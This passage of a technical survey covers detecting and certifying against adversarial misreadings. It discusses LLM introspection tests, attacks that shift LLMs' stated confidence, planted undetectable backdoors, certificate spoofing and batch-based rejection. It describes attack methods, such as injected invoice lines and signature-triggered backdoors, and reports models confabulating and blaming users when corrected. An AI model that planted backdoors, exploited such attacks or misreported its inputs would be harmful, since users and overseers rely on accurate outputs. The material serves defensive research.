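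Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered replies while models were still writing them. In 19 open models, Cetoli replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", before the model continued. The benchmark asks no question about tampering. It measures whether the reply mentions the change, and how surprisal changes:

surprisal = −ln(probability of the chosen token)

Over the eight tokens after each swap, average surprisal was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in unaltered answers for all 19 models. An increase of 0.54 nats means that the typical probability of the chosen token fell by about 42%. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been switched. Replies that mentioned the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke by the model or a mistake in the user's question.

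Those explanations are wrong but not unreasonable, since nobody had told the models that their output might be changed, and typos are much more common than secret substitutions. The rise in surprisal is also weak evidence of detection, because the swaps led to replies that were mostly incoherent, repetitive or repeatedly returned to the odd word, and such text may be harder to predict anyway.

### Disturbances and misreadings

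These experiments all create a mismatch, either a concept that doesn't fit the conversation or words that the model would not have written. A misreading doesn't have to create one. Suppose the supplier's false line has led a model to report that an invoice needs no further approval. The correct answer is yes if the user asks, "Did you mean to say that?" and no if the user asks, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" A model with perfect knowledge of its own processing would give both answers and still be wrong about the invoice.

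Altered images are a less clear case because they do disturb a model's activations, though through the pixels. But a successful attack on the panda image produces activations that suggest a gibbon while the model is processing a picture of an animal. A gibbon fits that context far better than an injected thought about bread fits a conversation about something else. None of the introspection experiments described here used altered images, so how often a model would notice the disturbance is unknown.

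Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, come closest to connecting the two problems. They repeated the injection test but added a condition that left the activations alone and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could both distinguish injections from untouched trials, but they often labelled these prompts as injections too. When given a separate option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection option, while Qwen tended to report no manipulation.

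Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything unusual, which undermines the claim that they monitor their own activations. The result is mildly encouraging for catching misreadings, since a general sensitivity to oddness could extend to odd inputs. But a line recording Monday's approval looks like any other line on an invoice, unlike a prompt about an obsession, which is obviously odd.

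A model's account of what its input contained can also be wrong. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) found that six models with disturbed activations misreported what the user had asked for and sometimes blamed the user when corrected.

### Attacks on stated confidence

The confidence percentage a model states is more directly relevant to misreadings than its report of tampering, because the percentage is about whether the answer is right. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested these percentages mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old, with smaller tests on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

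They began with existing adversarial examples from a test of whether a text is positive or negative. These examples had been built to cause wrong answers, with no attempt to affect confidence. The examples lowered the models' accuracy, but average stated confidence fell by 5% at most.

Another test, by Obadinma and Zhu, suggests why. They deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often as the questions became unintelligible, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the words gone. Because the model's stated confidence depends so little on the question, we can't learn much from it about whether the model has understood the question.

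The researchers then attacked the model's stated confidence percentages, using them to guide small changes in wording that would lower them. Someone planning a confident misreading would want to raise them instead. Successful attacks lowered confidence by about 20 points on average, but the share of questions affected ranged from less than 5% to 85%. The changes also often altered half or more of the answers. On GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, average confidence fell by 4 to 7 points, and between 13% and 27% of the correct answers changed.

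They also tried adding a fixed set of words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. The table shows the average fall in confidence, in percentage points, and the share of originally correct answers that changed.

| Words added | Llama-3-8B: fall in confidence | Llama-3-8B: correct answers changed | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence | GPT-3.5: correct answers changed |
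|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words about confidence | 0.3 | 45.2% | 0.8 | 5.9% |
| Words chosen by a search | 10.3 | 55.9% | 1.6 | 6.9% |
| Natural-sounding text chosen by a search | 3.4 | 7.2% | 6.7 | 6.5% |

The search clearly caused the fall in confidence, but it did not cause most of the changed answers. On Llama-3-8B, random words changed nearly as many correct answers as the words found by the search, but barely changed average confidence.

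Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence. They note that such attacks are possible but have less room to work, because the models rarely give low percentages to begin with. An attacker who gets a model to misread an input will therefore usually get a high percentage along with the wrong answer. Phrases that asked the models to change how they expressed confidence also caused very large shifts, much as a claim of certainty in an injected note defeated gates based on token probabilities.

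Most of the defences failed, and some did harm. One paraphrased the prompt before the model answered, and another, SmoothLLM, made random changes to several copies of the prompt and combined the results. Both rely on rewording to disrupt an attack while leaving ordinary prompts largely unaffected, but rewording also makes the model's stated confidence unstable. SmoothLLM changed the stated percentage on at least 71% of the prompts that contained no attack, and across the two defences the shifts were as large as 43 points. Two screening tools, a filter for improbable text and LLM-Guard, were also tested. In most cases, both let through the majority of the prompts that had lowered the model's confidence.

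## Why detecting a misreading is about as hard as reading correctly

Most of the detectors described so far did much worse when attackers targeted them. Careless design explains some of those failures, but detecting a misreading is also about as hard as reading correctly. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that stops every attack within some distance could turn it into a classifier that reads correctly under every attack within half that distance. Nobody knows how to build very robust classifiers, so a claim to have built a very robust detector deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built a very robust classifier.

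### Two errors detected, one corrected

The idea comes from error-correcting codes. Suppose someone sends a yes or no over a noisy line as three digits, 000 for no and 111 for yes. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets something like 010 or 011, which isn't a code word, and so knows there was an error. If noise flips all three, the receiver gets the other code word and can't tell that anything went wrong. The code therefore detects up to two errors.

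The receiver can also try to correct errors by choosing the nearer code word. This works after one error, because 010 is one digit away from 000 and two away from 111. After two errors, the receiver can still detect that something is wrong, but it will choose the wrong code word. For example, 000 may arrive as 011, which is nearer to 111.

Any code that detects two errors can correct one. If a received word were one error away from two code words, those code words would be at most two errors apart, and two errors could turn one into the other undetected. By the same argument, any code that detects 2k errors can correct k. In Tramèr's analogy, the unaltered image is the code word and the adversarial example is the received word.

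### The theorem and its converse

Both theorems are about error rates under a worst-case attacker. For a classifier f and an ordinary input x with correct label y,

robust risk at ε = P[some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y]

where d is the distance. For a detector, which may refuse altered inputs, the definition changes to

robust risk with detection at ε = P[f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε gets a label other than y]

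As before, refusing the ordinary input x counts as an error. Robust accuracy is one minus robust risk. Plain risk, with no attacker, is the share of ordinary inputs that the system fails to label correctly.

The first theorem starts with a detector whose risk is α and whose robust risk with detection is β at distance ε. Tramèr uses it to construct a classifier with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2.

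Suppose a detector meets the standard on the panda photograph at ε = 8/255, and an attacker alters the photograph by up to 4/255. The new classifier first runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs that label, which must be "panda" because the altered image is within 8/255 of the original.

If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all the images within 4/255 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. There is at least one to find, since the original photograph is within 4/255 and the detector accepts it. The search may turn up a different image, x′, but by the triangle inequality

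d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within 8/255 of the original panda, and the detector must also label it "panda". If the search finds nothing, the classifier outputs a random label, but this can happen only if the detector also rejects the original photograph.

The classifier therefore fails only on images where the detector also fails, which gives the bound β. On ordinary images the classifier copies every label the detector gives, so its plain risk is at most α.

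The converse turns a classifier whose robust risk is β at distance ε/2 into a detector whose risk and robust risk with detection at distance ε are both at most β. The detector labels the input using the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of the input for an image that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it refuses to answer, and otherwise it gives the label.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels everything within ε/2 of the panda, and an attacker moves the image by up to ε. If the detector accepts the result as "gibbon", then the classifier must label everything within ε/2 of the altered image "gibbon". But the image halfway between the two is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to label it "panda" and "gibbon" at once. (Tramèr states the result for any distance. This step needs a halfway point, which the usual image distances provide but some others don't.)

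### Checking published detectors

The theorem lets readers check a detector's claimed robust accuracy without attacking it, by comparing the claim with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. A CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and others had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This claim implies that a classifier with 75% robust accuracy exists at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time reached 30%.

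Many papers give a false-alarm rate and a miss rate instead of robust accuracy. In those cases Tramèr used the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − false-alarm rate − miss rate − ordinary error rate

For example, a detector by Raghuram and others had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy should be at least 56%. The actual figure could be higher, because the bound may count the same image twice.

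The table gives all the CIFAR-10 comparisons in Tramèr's survey. "Largest change" means the largest change to any one pixel value.

| Distance in the detector's claim | Detector's robust accuracy | Best classifier then known, at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Euclidean, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Euclidean, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Euclidean, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Largest change, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
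| Largest change, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Largest change, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Largest change, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

Over three datasets, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than any then known. Not all of these would have been breakthroughs, since one ImageNet detector implied a classifier that would score only 7%, compared with 5% for the best known. At the other extreme, a detector for handwritten digits implied a classifier that would score 74%, where the best known scored 0%. The detector's distance, 8.9, was greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often have swapped one digit for another.

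The detectors' designers may still have reported their experiments accurately. Most tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. The theorem casts doubt only on that interpretation. Adaptive attacks have since broken many of the surveyed detectors.

Classifiers have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so no classifier on that list can beat 75.28% at 10/255 or 13/255. The last two detectors in the table would still imply robust accuracies of 81% and 80% at those budgets.

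The true gap is probably wider, because robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. In *MeanSparse* (2024), the source of the record, a small network's robust accuracy fell from 49% at 8/255 to 37% at 10/255 and 24% at 13/255. On ImageNet, the record is 62.12% at 4/255, while one surveyed detector implied 76% at 5/255. The leaderboard can't be used to judge the detector at a Euclidean budget of 2.9, because the only Euclidean budget it covers is 0.5, where the record is 87.28%.

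These records are measured using attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports running 17 attacks in sequence on leading CIFAR-10 classifiers. For three of the classifiers, robust accuracy was only 0.10 to 0.14 points below the leaderboard's standard test result.

MeanSparse, the record holder, takes an adversarially trained network and replaces activations close to their average with the average itself. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but it also hides gradients, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. On a small network, the technique raised robust accuracy from 51.6% to 53.9%, and an attack designed around it lowered that only to 53.6%, so most of the gain seems real.

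Certificates avoid the problem of weak attacks because each is a proof. One published classifier had a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, so the converse theorem predicts a detector with 39% at 8/255. A separately developed detector achieved 37%. At twice those distances, the classifier achieved 33% and the detector 32%. The figures match closely, but there are only two pairs. Tramèr also points out that unlimited computation would clearly help with certificates, since one could in principle check every image within the distance.

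### What the theorem leaves open

The constructed classifier is fully specified, but its guarantee depends on an exhaustive search that nobody could run. Within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to nine values, so there are about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A gradient search would be faster but might miss every image that the detector accepts. A practical robust detector could therefore exist without providing a practical robust classifier.

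Detection also keeps an advantage, because the theorem matches a classifier robust at one distance with a detector robust at twice that distance. The small network in MeanSparse had a robust accuracy of 68.9% at 4/255 and 49.1% at 8/255. Tramèr's converse would turn it into a detector with a robust accuracy of 68.9% at 8/255, nearly 20 points higher than the classifier's at the same distance.

The constructed detector refuses any image, attacked or not, that has a differently labelled image within 4/255. It would therefore handle only 68.9% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 84.6% for the original network. Turning a detector into a classifier causes no such loss of accuracy.

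Some results about classifiers carry over to detectors, with the distance adjusted. If every robust classifier for a task must give up some ordinary accuracy or use more training data, so must every robust detector. Results about computation don't carry over in this way. Researchers have built artificial tasks for which a robust classifier exists but is too hard to learn in practice, and a detector for such a task might still be easy to learn.

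The theorem also needs a proper distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, violates it. One small patch in the top left corner of an image and another in the bottom right are each a small change, but no small patch covers both, so the combined change isn't small by this measure.

Injected text, such as the fraudulent supplier's false line, has no obvious distance limit to halve, but a simpler version of the argument still works. Suppose a detector accepts the honest invoice with the right answer and never gives a wrong one, whatever the supplier writes in the notes. Someone with the tampered invoice could then keep replacing the notes until the detector accepted a version, and its answer would have to be right. So a detector like this can succeed only where the rest of the invoice already determines the answer.

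### Is computation the obstacle?

How suspicious we should be of a strong detector depends on how surprising a slow but robust classifier would be. The existence of such a classifier wouldn't be surprising by itself, because people presumably read slightly altered photographs correctly. But the theorem also gives a way to build one that needs no training data beyond what the detector used, only a great deal of computation when it reads an image.

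Tramèr argues that lack of computation isn't the main limit on robust classifiers. One reason is a proof by Schmidt and others that, for a simple artificial task, robustness requires more data however much computation is available. Another is that adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is in classifying new images robustly.

More recent classifiers mostly fit this picture. *MeanSparse* gives results for two leading CIFAR-10 networks before adding its technique. Under the same attack, they correctly read 93.4% and 94.7% of the training images but only 73.9% and 73.5% of the test images. This gap of about 20 points suggests a shortage of data.

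Data and computation are hard to separate, however, because computation can evidently replace new photographs to some extent. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71.07% to 73.71% with more computation and a training set made up largely of images from generative models. They also trained a network on generated images alone, and it reached 71.7%. But large increases in computation bring only small gains. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips, even with unlimited data.

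All that computation went into training, whereas Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation after it receives the image. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that computing at this later stage can help in principle. The defender publishes a model, and an attacker studies it before sending a batch of questions. For a specially built task, and under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who computes further after seeing the questions can withstand attackers who would beat any fixed model produced with the same training budget.

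The task is generative (a question can have many valid answers) and was constructed only for the proof. For classification, Gluch and colleagues instead prove that if one side has roughly the square of the other's resources, every task that is easy enough to learn has either a defence or a single attack that works on all the smaller defenders without looking unusual. They don't establish which of the two exists for classifying photographs.

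Tramèr's argument about computation is therefore reasonable for images, but it isn't guaranteed to hold. Extra reasoning helped language models resist injected instructions, as described earlier, but it did little against altered images. Until someone finds a way to use computation at reading time to classify images robustly, a detector whose results imply a large advance in robust classification is more likely to have been tested against weak attacks.

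### Flaws that nobody can find but anyone can wash out

Cryptographers have studied a related problem in which the attacker trains the model and plants a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets the attacker cause misreadings at will. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. A developer who had planted a backdoor could charge tax evaders for tiny changes, such as a different abbreviation in an address, that make the model pass a fraudulent return.

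*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a backdoor planted by a model's developer can be impossible to find, under standard cryptographic assumptions. One construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. The developer adds a hidden check for a valid signature encoded in the details of the input, and the model changes its answer when the check succeeds. Nobody can produce an input that triggers the backdoor without the secret key, so testing the model with queries reveals nothing. For certain models built on randomly chosen features, the developer can tamper with the random numbers used in training to hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data.

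Users can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without finding it. Suppose someone has rigged a calculator that adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) so that it gets 20 + 30 wrong. Instead of entering 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, adds it to 20 and subtracts it from 30. This gives 77 and, modulo 100, 73, which the calculator correctly adds to get 50. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. As long as the calculator is right on most sums, the person who rigged it can't control the result, because the user doesn't rely on the rigged sum.

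*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes a version for problems where the true answer is a polynomial function of the input. The user draws a random line through the original input, asks the model about other points on the line, fits a curve to the answers and reads off the curve's value at the original input. For a quadratic function, three points are enough. If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three answers are right at least two thirds of the time, so repeating the procedure makes an error unlikely.

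Goldwasser and colleagues extend this approach to real-valued inputs and to data that only roughly follow a linear or polynomial rule. They guarantee that the corrected answers will be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, though any single answer can still be wrong. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be trustworthy, and the user can check the model's average accuracy on trusted examples. Testing only points close to the input wouldn't be enough, because the developer could have corrupted the model's answers at all of those points.

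This is consistent with the link between detection and correction, because "undetectable" here means that nobody can tell a rigged model from an honestly trained one in advance. If someone submits a rigged input, the corrected answer may differ from the model's, and that difference is a warning. But correction needs a known rule connecting the answer for one input to the answers for random others. Addition has such a rule, while nobody has found one that would recover "panda" from the labels of randomly chosen photographs. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

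## What can be guaranteed without an outside check

For photographs, which follow no rule like the one for addition, the usual guarantee is a certificate, a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given photograph. A certificate doesn't show that the output is correct, because the model could give the same wrong reading for all of those inputs.

### Randomized smoothing

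Nobody can check every image near a photograph of a panda. Randomized smoothing gets around this by building a new classifier from the votes of an existing one, called the base classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the labels.
3. Output the most common label.

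Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how stable the winning label is. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change to the image shorter than R can alter the winner:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Distances here are Euclidean, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

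The proof works because changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, a change of length d cannot lower the winner's share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, the share starts at 99%. A change of length 1 leaves it at 63% or more, and lowering it to 50% takes a change of at least 1.16. The argument assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size.

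In practice the operator has to estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A. They then set p_B to 1 − p_A and abstained unless the bound was above one half. The chance of issuing a false certificate was at most 0.1%. The method also requires that the attacker can't predict the noise, an assumption that *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states explicitly.

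The table gives their results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Read correctly without an attack | Read correctly and certified at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to read. Certification is also slow. Each certificate took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Getting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of ordinary images. An attacker can also force it to abstain by pushing the vote close to a tie.

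Changing every number in a 224-by-224 colour image by one step on the 0–255 scale moves the image by 1.5, which is more than the certified radius of 1.16. The certificate therefore doesn't cover every change of one brightness step, let alone eight. It covers a slight rotation only if the rotated image falls within the radius, which is unlikely. A certificate for text needs a different measure of distance, such as the number of edited characters. One that covered five edits would not cover an extra sentence on an invoice.

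### What a certificate rules out

The certificate is centred on the image the system received. If an attacker has already turned the panda into a "gibbon", a radius of 1.16 means every image within 1.16 of the altered one is also classified as "gibbon". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate guarantees a minimum distance to the nearest image with a different label, and that if the system misread the image, that label may be the correct one.

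*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, with a probability of 0.75. It certifies every image but is right only when the image happens to have that label. The paper proves that such a classifier can reach any average certified radius if it uses enough noisy copies of each image.

A certificate rules out a misreading under two conditions. The first is that the attacker moved the original image by at most ε and the received image has a certified radius greater than ε. The original then lies inside the certified region, so the smoothed classifier gives both images the same label. The second is that the classifier reads the original correctly, which means it has also read the received image correctly.

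A system can therefore use certificates to filter readings, accepting a reading only if R is greater than ε and deferring the rest. Apart from the small chance of a false certificate, no attack within ε can then raise the share of inputs that are accepted and wrong above the classifier's ordinary error rate.

For the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 and a gate set at ε = 0.5, an attack of length 0.5 can shrink an image's radius by at most 0.5, so the 37% of images with a correct label and a radius of at least 1.0 still pass with the correct label. At most 43% of images can pass with a wrong label, because that is the error rate without an attack. The gate either defers the remaining 20% or accepts them with the right label.

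The attacker therefore can't create new accepted errors. No detector without a proof provides this guarantee. But an attacker who supplies their own photographs can look for one that the classifier already misreads and send it unaltered.

### Spoofed certificates

An attacker can also change an image by more than the distance the certificate covers. The Shadow Attack, introduced in *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020), makes changes that are large in Euclidean distance but hard to notice. These changes tend to be smooth and mostly lighten or darken parts of the picture without altering its colours. To get a large certificate as well as a wrong label, the attack adds noise to hundreds of copies of the altered image and adjusts the image until most of the copies get the same wrong label.

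One version of the attack always caused a misreading on the images for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. In one example, a certified ImageNet classifier labeled a black swan as a hook. The table compares average certified radii before and after the attack.

| Images | σ | Natural images | Misread images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
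| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper's text describes the misread images as having larger radii on average, but that isn't true of the last two rows. The attack may have been weaker on ImageNet because, to save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels. The misread ImageNet images still received substantial certificates. On CIFAR-10, an operator who trusted images with larger radii would have trusted the attacked ones more.

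Interval bound propagation, which produces a different kind of certificate, was no more reliable. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the ranges of the final logits show that no other label can win, the image gets a certificate. On smaller CIFAR-10 networks trained for this method at 8/255, an average of 28% of natural images were both correctly labelled and certified. After the attack, 33% of images were both wrongly labelled and certified.

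None of these certificates was false. Small further changes to the black swan picture would still leave it labelled "hook". Researchers have also used certificates to improve attacks, since an attacker who knows the radius knows how far an input must move before its label can change. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that an attack guided this way found the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

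### Rejecting readings with a small lead

For some networks, the operator can get a guarantee from the margin, which is the winning logit's lead over the runner-up. A designer can limit how fast an attack can change the margin by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, L. If an input moves by some distance, the vector of logits moves by at most L times that distance.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use this to prove a bound on attacked inputs. An attacker first has to cancel the correct label's lead, and only the rest of the budget can build a lead for the wrong one:

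margin of the wrong reading ≤ √2 × L × ε − margin of the original reading

If L is 1 and ε is 0.5, the attacker can shift the lead by up to 0.71. If the original label led by 0.30, the wrong label can lead by at most 0.41. The operator doesn't know the original lead, but it can't be negative, so rejecting every input whose top label leads by 0.71 or less catches every change of label within the budget. On CIFAR-10, with a network designed to keep L at 1, the method caught every attack and had the lowest false-alarm rate of the certified detectors compared.

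Designing a network this way usually makes it less accurate, and the bounds researchers can compute for ordinary networks are too loose to use. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L near each image. The simpler of their two detectors amounts to attacking the received image within ε and rejecting it if the label changes. A perfect search would always expose a successful attack, because the original image is within ε and has a different label. But the detector uses a gradient search, which can fail to find a label change, and an adaptive attacker could try to build an image on which it fails.

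The detectors rejected every adversarial example tested on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and between 62% and 82% of these rejections met the conditions for a formal proof. Those conditions involve the margin of the original image, so researchers can check them in an experiment, but an operator who sees only the altered image can't tell which rejections meet them.

False alarms are the larger problem. At ε = 0.5, the more elaborate detector rejected 93.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, because an attacker could have changed the classifier's label for nearly all of them. Adversarial training lowered the false alarm rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. With a vision transformer and ε = 0.1, it caught every attack and had a false alarm rate of 3.6%.

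Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, found that in most adversarially trained networks the margin is a good warning even without a proof. They measured how far each test image was from the nearest change of label, then checked whether the margin could identify the images whose label an attacker could change within 8/255. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 for 17 of 19 CIFAR-10 networks and all 13 CIFAR-100 networks. It was 0.67 and 0.83 for the other two CIFAR-10 networks. A small extra network trained to estimate the distance raised those two values to 0.88 and 0.94.

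This warning takes almost no computation. It identifies images that would be easy to attack but, unlike a detector, does not show whether an image has been attacked or misread. The adversarial examples used to measure the distances also had small margins, as expected from an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Ngnawé and colleagues leave the study of inputs crafted to defeat the warning to future work.

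### Limits on confidence in foreign inputs

A proof can also set an upper limit on a classifier's confidence on inputs unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues' training method kept confidence on noise low under the attack they tried, but interval bounds can guarantee a limit that holds for every attack within the perturbation budget.

Suppose someone shows an airplane to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. The interval bounds show that, for any change within ε, the cat logit stays between 1.0 and 2.0 and the dog logit between 1.5 and 2.5. Confidence in "dog" is highest if the dog logit is 2.5 and the cat logit is 1.0:

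highest confidence in "dog" = 1 / [1 + exp(1.0 − 2.5)] = 82%

The same calculation gives at most 62% for "cat", so a gate set at 90% will defer every version of this airplane within the budget.

Useful limits like these usually require training the network to keep its intervals narrow. Cullen and colleagues note that this restricts the choice of network and takes a lot of time and memory as networks grow. Each limit also applies only to the foreign images for which someone has computed it. A developer who proves that 95% of a collection of airplane pictures stay below the gate has proved nothing about pictures of ships. Such limits don't help with a picture of a cat that an attacker has altered to read as "dog", because the classifier is supposed to be confident about cats and dogs.

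### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct label. Suppose an operator has 999 labelled images from the same source as future inputs. The operator scores the correct label of each image and finds the threshold that 900 of the 999 scores reach. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score reaches the threshold. The correct label's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the set contains that label at least 90% of the time.

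An attack breaks this argument because an altered image no longer comes from the same source. Randomized smoothing can repair it if the score is a label's share of the noisy votes. The limit on how far the winner's share can fall applies to every label's share, so the operator can lower the threshold, τ, to allow for the worst change within ε:

adjusted threshold = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − ε/σ)

With τ = 0.35, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the adjusted threshold is 0.19. Suppose that after an attack on a panda picture the votes are 48% for gibbon, 30% for panda and 20% for sloth bear. The original threshold gives a set containing only "gibbon". The adjusted threshold gives all three labels, which includes the correct one, but the user still has to work out which it is. At ε = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.08 and the sets grow further. Adding more noise reduces the adjustment but makes the votes less accurate.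 The operator also has to allow for error in estimating the votes.

An operator could accept sets with a single label and defer the others. At most 10% of all inputs would then be accepted and wrong. But if only a fifth of inputs produced a single label, up to half of the accepted labels could be wrong. Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average. It holds against an attacker who alters randomly drawn ordinary images, but not against one who chooses the images.

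### Using a batch of unlabelled inputs

All the guarantees so far assume a limit on how far an attacker can move an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes that limit. The learner trains on labelled examples from an ordinary source. An attacker who knows everything about the resulting classifier can then replace any number of the test inputs with anything. The learner sees the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before deciding which ones to answer.

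Judging inputs in a batch matters because an attacker who finds one misread input can send it a thousand times. A classifier that judges each input separately will misread it every time, but in a batch the repetition is visible.

Suppose the correct rule labels numbers positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. If the training examples are negative at 1 and 8 and positive at 3 and 5, the interval starts between 1 and 3 and ends between 5 and 8. A learner that declines to answer in those two gaps and answers everywhere else makes no errors.

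The problem is harder if every training example is negative. The interval could be in any gap between neighbouring examples, and rejecting the inputs in every gap would reject nearly everything. Instead, the learner can reject only inputs in gaps that contain more than, say, 10 test inputs, and answer "negative" elsewhere. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 10 errors however the attacker chose the inputs. With 1,000 training examples and 1,000 ordinary test inputs, a gap contains one test input on average, and this rule would reject only about 0.6% of the test inputs.

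Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this to other kinds of rule:

1. Train a classifier, h, that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Among the other classifiers of the same type that fit those examples, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If it disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which the two disagree, then repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

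(Here ε is a share of errors, not a perturbation budget.) Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. To carry out step 2, the algorithm looks for the classifier c with the highest value of

share of accepted test inputs where c and h differ − (n + 1) × share of training examples where they differ

where n is the number of training examples. A single disagreement on the training data costs more than any possible gain on the test batch, so the chosen classifier always fits the training data.

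The correct rule also fits the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, so h is wrong on at most that share. Rejectron never rejects a training example. Ordinary test inputs come from the same source, so it rejects few of them.

With n training examples and n test inputs, both the share of errors and the share of ordinary inputs rejected are at most

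ε* = √[(2d/n) × log₂(2n)] + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

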